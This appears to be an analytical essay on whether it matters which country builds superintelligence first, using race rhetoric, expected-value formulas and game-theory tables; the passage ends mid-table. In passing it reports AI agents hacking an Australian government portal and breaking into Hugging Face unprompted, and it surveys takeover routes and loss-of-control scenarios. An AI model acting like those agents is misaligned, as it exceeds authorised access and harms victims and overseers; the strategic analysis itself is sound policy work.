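# Does It Matter Who Builds Superintelligence? Loss of Control, Misuse and Abundance Compared

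## The claim that a rival must not get there first

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but American and Chinese companies are improving their systems quickly, and many politicians and executives in the United States argue that their country has to build one before China does. They usually argue that if the United States slows down, China will build superintelligence first and the United States will lose.

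The strength of this argument depends on how much the outcome varies with the builder, meaning the state, company or leader that first creates a superintelligence. The outcome may be the same whoever the builder is if the system cannot be controlled, but a builder that can control it has choices to make, which gives everyone else reason to care who the builder is.

### Slogans in Washington and Beijing's answer

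At a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He indicated that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." On 13 September, President Donald Trump was asked in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*.

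Democrats say much the same. In November 2025, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware and the Republican Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. Coons said that the country's prosperity and safety rest "on our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Unlike Trump, he said what losing would mean: stronger Chinese weapons, more cyberattacks on American industry, and long-term damage to the economy and national security.

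Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement alongside an earlier essay against AI safety regulation, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

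Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a more careful version of this claim. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he asked the industry to slow down, but only as much as the American lead over China allows, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. How much slowing that permits depends on how large a lead the United States needs, which is hard to pin down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, while commentators went on saying that China was catching up. If the required lead depends on how anxious people feel, no actual lead will be large enough to permit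 a slowdown.

Chinese officials publicly deny that there is a race to win. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said in June 2026 that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Anadolu's *China rejects AI rivalry, calls for cooperation* (2026). After Amodei's essay called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Two weeks later Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, proposed in a Newsweek interview that the two countries install "guardrails and brakes" together, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*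 (2026).

Other Chinese statements come closer to a mirror image of the American claim, with the United States as the rival that must not get there first. Chen Yixin, a top security official, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason China pursues leadership itself.

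Beijing has not offered to slow down either. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes the Chinese position as roughly that the Americans are welcome to slow down if they fear their own systems will escape control. This lends some support to Bessent's prediction that China will not pause. But Rapley doubts that China takes this position because it wants to win. He thinks the Americans are running a sprint to superintelligence while the Chinese are running a marathon.

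Both governments have shifted their positions slightly since then. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later and afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks records this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His administration now uses "superintelligence"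 to mean AI in general, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) explains, so its statements do not necessarily refer to a system beyond human level.

Countries outside the race have to live with its outcome, and people there can think it reckless but still care who wins. An editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint reported that onlookers were wondering whether the rivalry had drawn the world into a "doom spiral". Mint's own more immediate concern was that people would use AI against one another. Yet it still wanted the United States to lead in writing the rules, because it thought democracies would almost surely write better ones.

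### How the claim entered American politics

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies were soon using the plan to argue for their interests in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, argued that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors made the same argument for military spending, as did the National Security Commission on AI, which was led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and had many members from industry. In 2021 the commission recommended a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer, the source for this history, puts the Defense Department's AI budget request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion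 in 2024.

Up to this point the race was about markets and weapons, where a country can fall behind and later recover. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the idea spread among officials in the Biden administration that AI matching human abilities was near and would arrive suddenly. They came to think that the first country to have it would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. On this view, coming second was worth nothing. Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both published essays in 2024 that argued for securing such a lead.

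The Biden administration then sought to hold China back. It had already restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, and it continued to treat chips as the choke point. Trump kept the premise but turned to deregulation. On his first day back in office he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was relaying talk of a "Sputnik moment". The White House later titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The two administrations drew different policies from the same claim, so the claim by itself settles rather little about what a government should do.

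### Who gains from the claim

Critics accuse companies of talking about China to avoid regulation and win public money. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Palantir and Scale AI, for example, pressed for military AI spending with warnings about China and won large defence contracts in the same period. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* gives the example of the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who said on CNN that people who want China to take over American democracy should "just stop building data centers". He was facing local opposition to a 9-gigawatt data centre he plans to build in Utah. The article also cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed such construction in their own area.

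None of this proves that the speakers are insincere, and Transformer grants that some of them are true believers with legitimate concerns. One test of sincerity is whether people hold to the claim when it would cost American companies money. In December 2025 senators of both parties backed a bill to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would take customers away from American chipmakers. Cotton called the bill crucial to winning the AI race, and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen said that permitting the sales would be "tantamount to surrendering" an American advantage, in a press release from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2025). Amodei's case is more mixed. He invokes China while asking for a slower pace that would bind his own company, which someone dodging regulation would not do, but the chip restrictions he favours would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

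People who want to slow down also have their motives questioned. The Mint editorial quotes analysts at the data firm PitchBook, who regard the big companies' calls for safety as market tactics because audits and complex rules would burden small competitors most. Since suspicion of motives applies both to those who want to race and to those who want to slow down, it can't show which side is right. Whether it would be worse for China to build superintelligence first depends on what the system would do and who would direct it.

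### Four terms

A chess program on a phone beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would outperform the best chemists, lawyers, generals and programmers as clearly as that program outperforms grandmasters, and it would do so in all their fields at once.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builder did not intend. Something similar happens in a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish. The manager wants satisfied customers, but the staff learn to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. Developers likewise train AI systems on measures of success that only approximate what they want, and a capable system may find ways to score well that the developers did not anticipate.

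Loss of control means that no human can correct or stop a misaligned system. A navigation error that sends a driver onto a closed road is a nuisance, but it would be dangerous if the driver couldn't steer or brake. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. That is serious misbehaviour, but it is not loss of control as long as the company can shut the agents down.

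Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years or decades, so people could do much less to prepare for a fast one. A fast takeoff might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do the research faster. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, expects AI to be able to automate its own research soon. Wang, who paid for the "AI War" advertisement, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field, in a statement quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

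### Three ways it could go

Suppose first that the builder loses control. Its AI systems take over more and more of the research and become more capable than the staff who check them, until nobody can switch off a system with unintended goals. In a post reproduced in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The figure is one expert's judgement. The Mint editorial objects that such scenarios assume machines that do not exist yet, and that humans can still determine what AI is allowed to decide.

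Another possibility is gradual misuse, in which AI stays controllable and improves without any sudden jump, and governments use it in small steps for surveillance, repression, coercion or conquest. People give the orders throughout. For example, a police force that once needed an informer on every street can use software to read everyone's messages instead, and an army that plans faster than its neighbour's can make threats more easily.

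The hopeful possibility is a controlled superintelligence, which reliably does what its builder tells it to do, and with it abundance, meaning that AI produces so much that meeting everyone's material wants takes a tiny share of output. A house or a course of medical treatment would then cost the ruler about as little as a glass of tap water costs a host today. Leaders already disagree about whether the wealth would cross borders. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that American AI was bringing prosperity to people around the globe, while Xi had warned in July that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

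Whether it matters who builds superintelligence may depend on the outcome. If the builder loses control, the system's goals decide what happens, so everyone who tries to build superintelligence risks the same result. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warns that the race could become equally dangerous whoever wins it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*. The builder's identity would still matter if one country were more likely than the other to lose control. It matters a great deal under gradual misuse, because the same tools serve whatever purposes their owner has, and that owner may be one's own government as easily as a foreign one. With abundance, food and medicine could reach everyone under almost any ruler, but the freedom to criticise that ruler might not. The slogans don't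 distinguish between these cases. When Bessent says that nothing else would matter, he is imagining an AI strong enough to make the American defence budget useless, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI like that.

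## One button or two: how the argument works

A superintelligence that nobody can control is like a single button that does the same thing whoever presses it (the one-button case). If builders can control what they build, there are two buttons, one in Washington and one in Beijing, and each does something different (the two-button case).

In a one-button case, the outcome is the same whoever acts. If gas is leaking in a block of flats, it makes no difference which tenant strikes the match. In a two-button case, the outcome depends on who acts first, as when the first tenant to reach an unlocked safe in the hallway decides what happens to the money. Most people who talk about winning the AI race have something like a two-button case in mind.

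A one-button case need not be deadly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban, hold the deadly version, calling superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp" in *Aligned to whom?*. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to a benign version in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), where he expects almost any ruler who kept control of superintelligence to let people enjoy the results. They disagree about what the button does, but neither side would accept extra danger to change who presses it.

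Arguments for racing often mix the two cases. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) summarizes a common objection to slowing down, which is that people elsewhere would go fast, their competence would decide whether the world survives, and their values would shape the future if there is one. The worry about competence makes sense even if every superintelligence that escapes control does the same thing, but their values matter only if somebody stays in control.

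### How many builders try

People who believe in a single deadly button still have reason to care how many builders press it. Suppose each attempt to build superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, whoever makes it, and the risks are independent. If two builders try, the chance of surviving both attempts is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the risk of extinction is 19%. The risk rises to 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten.

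*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a description of such repeated gambles as "global Russian roulette" by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, writing with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper also points out that builders will disagree about what is safe. If five governments each estimate the danger and any of them can go ahead alone, the one with the lowest estimate decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

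The 19% figure assumes that the two builders' chances of failure are independent, which is doubtful because AI companies in both countries use similar training methods and read much of the same research. Suppose the 10% is the chance that a method they all rely on stops working at superhuman levels. Then either every attempt fails or none does, and the risk stays at 10% however many builders try. If they share only some weaknesses, the risk from two attempts lies between 10% and 19%. Shared knowledge can also lower the risk of each attempt, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues want the United States and China to work together on safety research, so that whoever deploys a superintelligence first is more likely to know how to align it.

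There may also be only one attempt, because the first builder to control a superintelligence might use it to stop everyone else. Anthony Aguirre lists this as one of four possible endings of a race in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Supporters of racing can therefore reply to the arithmetic that one attempt with a 10% risk, by a builder who then prevents any others, is safer than two independent attempts with a combined risk of 19%. This reply works only if the winner can and will stop the others, and if rushing to be first has not raised the risk of its own attempt above 19%.

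### Survival against the choice of winner

Someone deciding whether to race has to weigh a better chance that the right side wins against a worse chance that anybody stays in control. Put extinction at 0 and the best possible outcome at 1, and count loss of control as extinction. Let p be the chance that the builder loses control and q the chance that the preferred builder finishes first. V_A is the value of a world in which the preferred builder controls superintelligence, and V_B the value of one in which the rival does. Then:

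Expected value = (1 − p) × (q × V_A + (1 − q) × V_B)

The large bracket is the average value of a world that humans still control, weighted by how likely each side is to run it, and 1 − p is the chance of getting such a world. If V_A and V_B are equal, q makes no difference, and the only thing left to improve is the chance of keeping control. If p is 1, the outcome is worth 0 whoever wins. The winner matters only when p is below 1 and V_A and V_B differ, and it matters more the larger the difference is.

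Suppose that racing raises the preferred builder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 and its victory is worth 1. Racing also leaves less time for testing, so p goes up. The table shows the loss of safety that would cancel the gain. The last column is for a 10% risk of losing control before the race.

| Value of the rival's victory (V_B) | Average value at q = 0.5 | Average value at q = 0.8 | Relative fall in the chance of keeping control that cancels the gain | Equivalent rise in p from 10% |
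|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | about 3% | to 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | about 29% | to 36% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | about 64% | to 68% |

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how two people can accept the same estimate of the danger and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who puts V_B at 0.9 should refuse to race if racing would raise the risk of losing control from 10% to 15%, while someone who puts it at 0.2 should accept a rise to 30%.

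A high V_B means that the rival's rule is much closer in value to the best outcome than to extinction, even for someone who disapproves of the rival. Alexander would put it high because he thinks superintelligence would produce so much that quarrels over shares wouldn't matter, while people who fear a permanent dictatorship would put it low. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on the risk that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that chance. If he would rather live under the Nazis than run even a small risk of extinction, his V_B for a Nazi victory was close to 1.

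A negative V_B means that a world under the rival would be worse than human extinction. Americans who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War were claiming this about communism. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If V_B is −0.5 and the preferred builder has less than a one-in-three chance of winning, the average value of a controlled world falls below 0. Someone who held these values would then hope for the loss of control, since extinction would be an improvement. Few people who talk this way are likely to accept that, which suggests that they have exaggerated how bad the rival's victory would be.

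Politicians rarely say what value of V_B they have in mind. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins sounds like a V_B of about 0. In an example Katzke and Futerman give with this value, American leaders are about to build superintelligence and think there is a 10% risk of losing control of it. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, and they consider Chinese dominance exactly as bad as ruin. They therefore build, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back.

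The Americans' decision would change if they rated a Chinese victory at 0.6. Suppose that China's attempt also carries a 10% risk and that a world without superintelligence is as good as an American victory. Holding back is then worth 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.91, while building is worth 0.90. The Americans now have a slight reason to wait, even though their estimates of the danger haven't changed.

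The formula also doesn't specify how much of its lead a builder gives up by being careful. Some precautions may sacrifice almost none of it. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that certain proposed safety tests would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million, while he expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. The tests would therefore cost at most a thousandth of the training budget. Tests this cheap hardly lower q, so they are worth doing even for someone who dreads a Chinese victory. Halting training for a year would lower q more.

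Choosing p and q separately is also misleading, because the same facts affect both. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and they think fast growth is also when losing control is most likely. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander criticizes people who dismiss alignment because they see AI as just another technology, but then say that a delay would lose a race of supreme importance. If these arguments are right, the easiest case for racing fails, because it is inconsistent to assume both a huge prize for finishing first and a small p. Racing could still be justified on other grounds.

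### The two games

The formula describes one side's decision, but each government also has to consider what the other will do. Game theorists use a small table to show how the two choices combine. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China. A world in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0.7 to both. These values are again illustrations.

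If building means certain death for all, the table looks like this:

| | China abstains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US abstains** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0 |
| **US builds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Building is never better than abstaining here. If China abstains, the United States loses everything by building, and if China builds, nothing the United States does matters. Two governments that understood this would not need a treaty. Grace compares such restraint to the world's not eating sand, because hardly anyone has an interest in eating it and everyone knows that. The argument is weaker when a government is sure its rival will build, because that government has nothing left to lose and so no selfish reason to abstain.

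Now suppose both governments could control a superintelligence perfectly, and each values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.1. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value for each is 0.55.

| | China abstains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US abstains** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 1 |
| **US builds** | 1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.55 |

The United States does better by building whether or not China builds. It gets 1 rather than 0.7 if China holds back, and 0.55 rather than 0.1 if China builds. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way, with America as the winner they dread. So both sides build and get 0.55 each, though both would have preferred the 0.7 from mutual restraint. People usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind when they call an AI race unavoidable.

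Most people who worry about losing control think it is possible but not certain. If whoever finishes first has a probability p of losing control, building alone is worth 1 − p. Once p exceeds 30%, that is less than the 0.7 each government gets if neither builds, so neither wants to build if the other abstains. But if one does build, the other still prefers to build too, because an even chance of winning is worth more than certain defeat.

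Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will too. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect, though the margin for error would be much narrower with the numbers in the tables above.

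Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is less hopeful because he considers a race that has already begun. If the rival is going ahead, a disaster would hit both countries whoever caused it. Each country then faces the same harm from a disaster whether it deploys or waits, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. A bigger disaster makes the race more harmful without making either side stop. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

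He contrasts this with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which governments can continue to hold back if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because the RAND model covers governments that have not yet started to race. Fear of disaster may therefore restrain governments more effectively before a race than during one.

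Tan's result depends on assuming that coming second is worth almost nothing and that a country cannot make disaster less likely by waiting. Suppose that an unhurried rival has a 20% risk of losing control and that a contest between two countries would raise it. If the rival's victory is valued at 0.1, joining the race is worthwhile unless the risk would rise above about 85%. If it is valued at 0.9, joining is a mistake if the risk would rise above about 24%. So a government that does not dread its rival may hold back even when the rival goes ahead.

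Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk at all. They score a safe victory as 1 and the worst defeat as 0, and let catastrophe cost any amount below that. Calling catastrophe far worse than defeat comes to the same thing as giving defeat a high V_B. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas translate into these results:

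- If V_B is below about 0.61, both states race.
- If it is between 0.61 and 0.90, both would rather pause together, but each races if it expects the other to.
- Above 0.90, each pauses whatever the other does.

The exact boundaries deserve little weight because the 15% is the researchers' reading of expert surveys, and a real pause would hardly remove all risk. They also find a more worrying case, in which one state is well ahead. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it pauses for safety, while the state behind races because it has no other chance of winning. American officials who expect China to exploit a slowdown are describing roughly this case. However, it only arises if the state behind is not very afraid of a catastrophe.

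Each government's beliefs about the other can therefore determine whether they race. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race takes hold. In a trust dilemma, American talk of an inevitable race would be a serious mistake, because it could help to start one that neither side wanted.

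Even a real race would not prove that racing is in anyone's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the race gives no city a reason to want the biggest horse.

### What the formula leaves out

People in third countries may care much less than Americans do about who wins. Suppose someone in Brazil rates an American victory at 0.6 and a Chinese one at 0.5. Raising America's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 would justify only a 5% relative fall in the chance of keeping control, compared with 29% for the American who puts V_B at 0.2. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person wants to sprint because he thinks he can do it more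 carefully than Bob, who might also sprint. If the ice breaks, everyone falls in, including people who did not care who arrived first.

The two-player tables also leave out third countries that might build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain. Aguirre asks what the United States would do about a sudden breakthrough in India or the United Arab Emirates, which would look as threatening as one in China.

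Treating a country as a single player also hides differences within it. A president may set V_A at 1 because he expects to be in charge. His citizens have reason to set it lower, since Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling an American superintelligence would gain as much power over other Americans as over foreigners.

A race could also end in war before anyone builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think one might if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The formula has no term for this danger. Including it would make racing less attractive even to someone confident about control.

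Deals could change the values that the formula takes as fixed. Tan proposes that the winner share part of the prize, which would make losing less frightening. If such a promise raised V_B from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss of safety worth accepting in the earlier example would drop from 29% to 13%. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, so the deal would have to bind both sides before either had won.

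Finally, the formula has one winner and one loser, and leaves out the size of the winner's lead. In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment, so trying to win would not always raise p. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the leader would want to do this, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A narrow lead may give the winner neither time for extra safety work nor much power. If the loser can build its own superintelligence a few months later, it may still be able to defend itself, and V_B would then describe a defeat that does not fully happen.

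## What finishing first would give the winner

How bad it would be to lose the race depends on how far ahead the winner is and how long its lead lasts. People who say that nothing else matters if China wins are assuming the largest possible lead, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The country with the world's best air force does not have such an advantage, because other countries can still deter it or join forces against it.

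The military part of such an advantage depends on the very fast growth that Katzke and Futerman consider necessary, because rivals could keep up with gradual growth or attack before it was complete. They add that superintelligence would have to stop nuclear-armed countries from retaliating. Even with superintelligence, a government that could still lose several cities would have to leave its rival alone.

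### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the military case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, inventing weapons day and night. A century of military progress might then take less than ten years. He compares the resulting advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he counts as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI speeds up AI research sufficiently.

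A two-year lead would also allow a six-month pause to work on alignment, but a country two months ahead would not dare to stop. He has little hope for a treaty, because either side could break it and win before the other had time to respond.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, starts from a different worry. He wants AI companies to slow down because their systems have begun to help build their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposes first placing independent evaluators inside the companies, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that a follow-up essay adds a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

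Amodei's reason for limiting the slowdown is close to Aschenbrenner's. As quoted by Bauschard, he says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if those risks caused no disaster, the projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He therefore wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To Beijing, this looks like a request to stay behind. The state-run China Daily said the American companies aimed in part "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

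Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or AI in more of its factories.

### Electricity, stealth bombers and nuclear weapons

Most inventions have not given their first owner much power over other countries. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but is now used in every developed country. Military inventions can matter more, but when the United States developed stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only somewhat worse. Nuclear weapons were different because countries without them had no weapon that was only slightly less destructive.

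Alexander thinks AI is normally like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind still has AI that is two years out of date. He makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which China might be six months ahead one night and have fusion power and starships the next morning. He is sceptical of this scenario because a shortage of computing power would slow the takeoff down. Everyone he knows who believes in a fast takeoff also expects the resulting AI to escape control.

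The Gulf War partly answers him. Iraq had tanks too, but they were older than the coalition's and nearly useless. A technology that both sides have can therefore decide a war if one side's version is far enough ahead, though in this case the gap was decades.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks the AI race has no finish line. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who’ll win AI race?*, he compares AI to cars that go faster every year. The difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. He expects the wider economy to depend much more on how people use AI than on which country had the best model first. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may be no use against the best. Being ahead would therefore matter more to security agencies than to hospitals or factories.

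### Four routes to dominance

Hacking is the winner's fastest route to dominance. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries through their computers before anyone had built a new weapon. The Hugging Face attack makes breaking in believable, but the case that breaking in would lead to taking over is weak. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster but not a conquest, because victims can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups, and a rival whose AI is a few months behind could use it to find and fix many of the same flaws. Some weapons may not be reachable online. Bauschard sensibly suggests asking whether the victim can detect the attack, counter it and recover from it.

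Disabling a rival's nuclear weapons would remove its last defence. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find every submarine, mouse-sized drones that sabotage the missiles, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile that remains. Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's launch of 300 missiles at Israel, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly shot down. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the other 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that Washington would risk even one major city to win a war with China. The intended victim could also build more missiles, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of trouble, which would make an accidental war more likely.

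The Gulf War comparison depends on a lead in AI producing a military lead through weapons research. The weak step is turning a design into weapons an army can use. Bauschard points out that Amodei's drones need minerals, parts, factories, trained units and a way to reach the battlefield. In 1991 the coalition led in weapons it had already built and practised with, and its enemy had no nuclear weapons. A lead in AI would have to become a similar lead in working weapons before the rival's AI caught up. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow this down, though he expects a billion superintelligent scientists to overcome them within years. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power, so even a victory that easy falls short of ruling the loser.

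Industrial growth would take longer to give the winner an advantage, but that advantage would be hard to resist. Aschenbrenner thinks economies could grow by tens of percent a year once robots do the physical work. An economy growing at 30% a year would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years, while one growing at 3% would be about a third larger. The richer country could then outproduce the other in any weapon. This assumes that the rival keeps growing at 3% for the whole decade. If two equal economies make the same jump to 30% growth a year apart, the first ends up only about 26% larger than the second.

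China may even be better placed for this route. By Aschenbrenner's own account, in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. It also controls rare earths used in American missiles and drones, and NDTV describes Washington as acting cautiously for that reason.

The routes could work better together. A winner might use hacking to delay its rival's AI projects while its own factories multiplied, which could turn a short lead into a long one. Whether anyone gets that chance depends partly on the size of the initial lead.

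### How many months ahead

Recent estimates put the United States between half a year and a little over a year ahead of China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) collects figures from the research organisation Epoch AI and the think tank Institute for Progress, and adds its own adjustment.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | American lead | Main weakness |
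|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Delay between comparable American and Chinese models, by public release | About 7 months | American companies often keep their best models in-house for months |
| ChinaTalk | The same delay, with an allowance for unreleased models | About 9 months | The extra two months are one writer's estimate |
| Institute for Progress | Lead that America's extra computing power should produce if China could not copy | About 13 months | Assumes that computing power will go on raising capability as it has so far |

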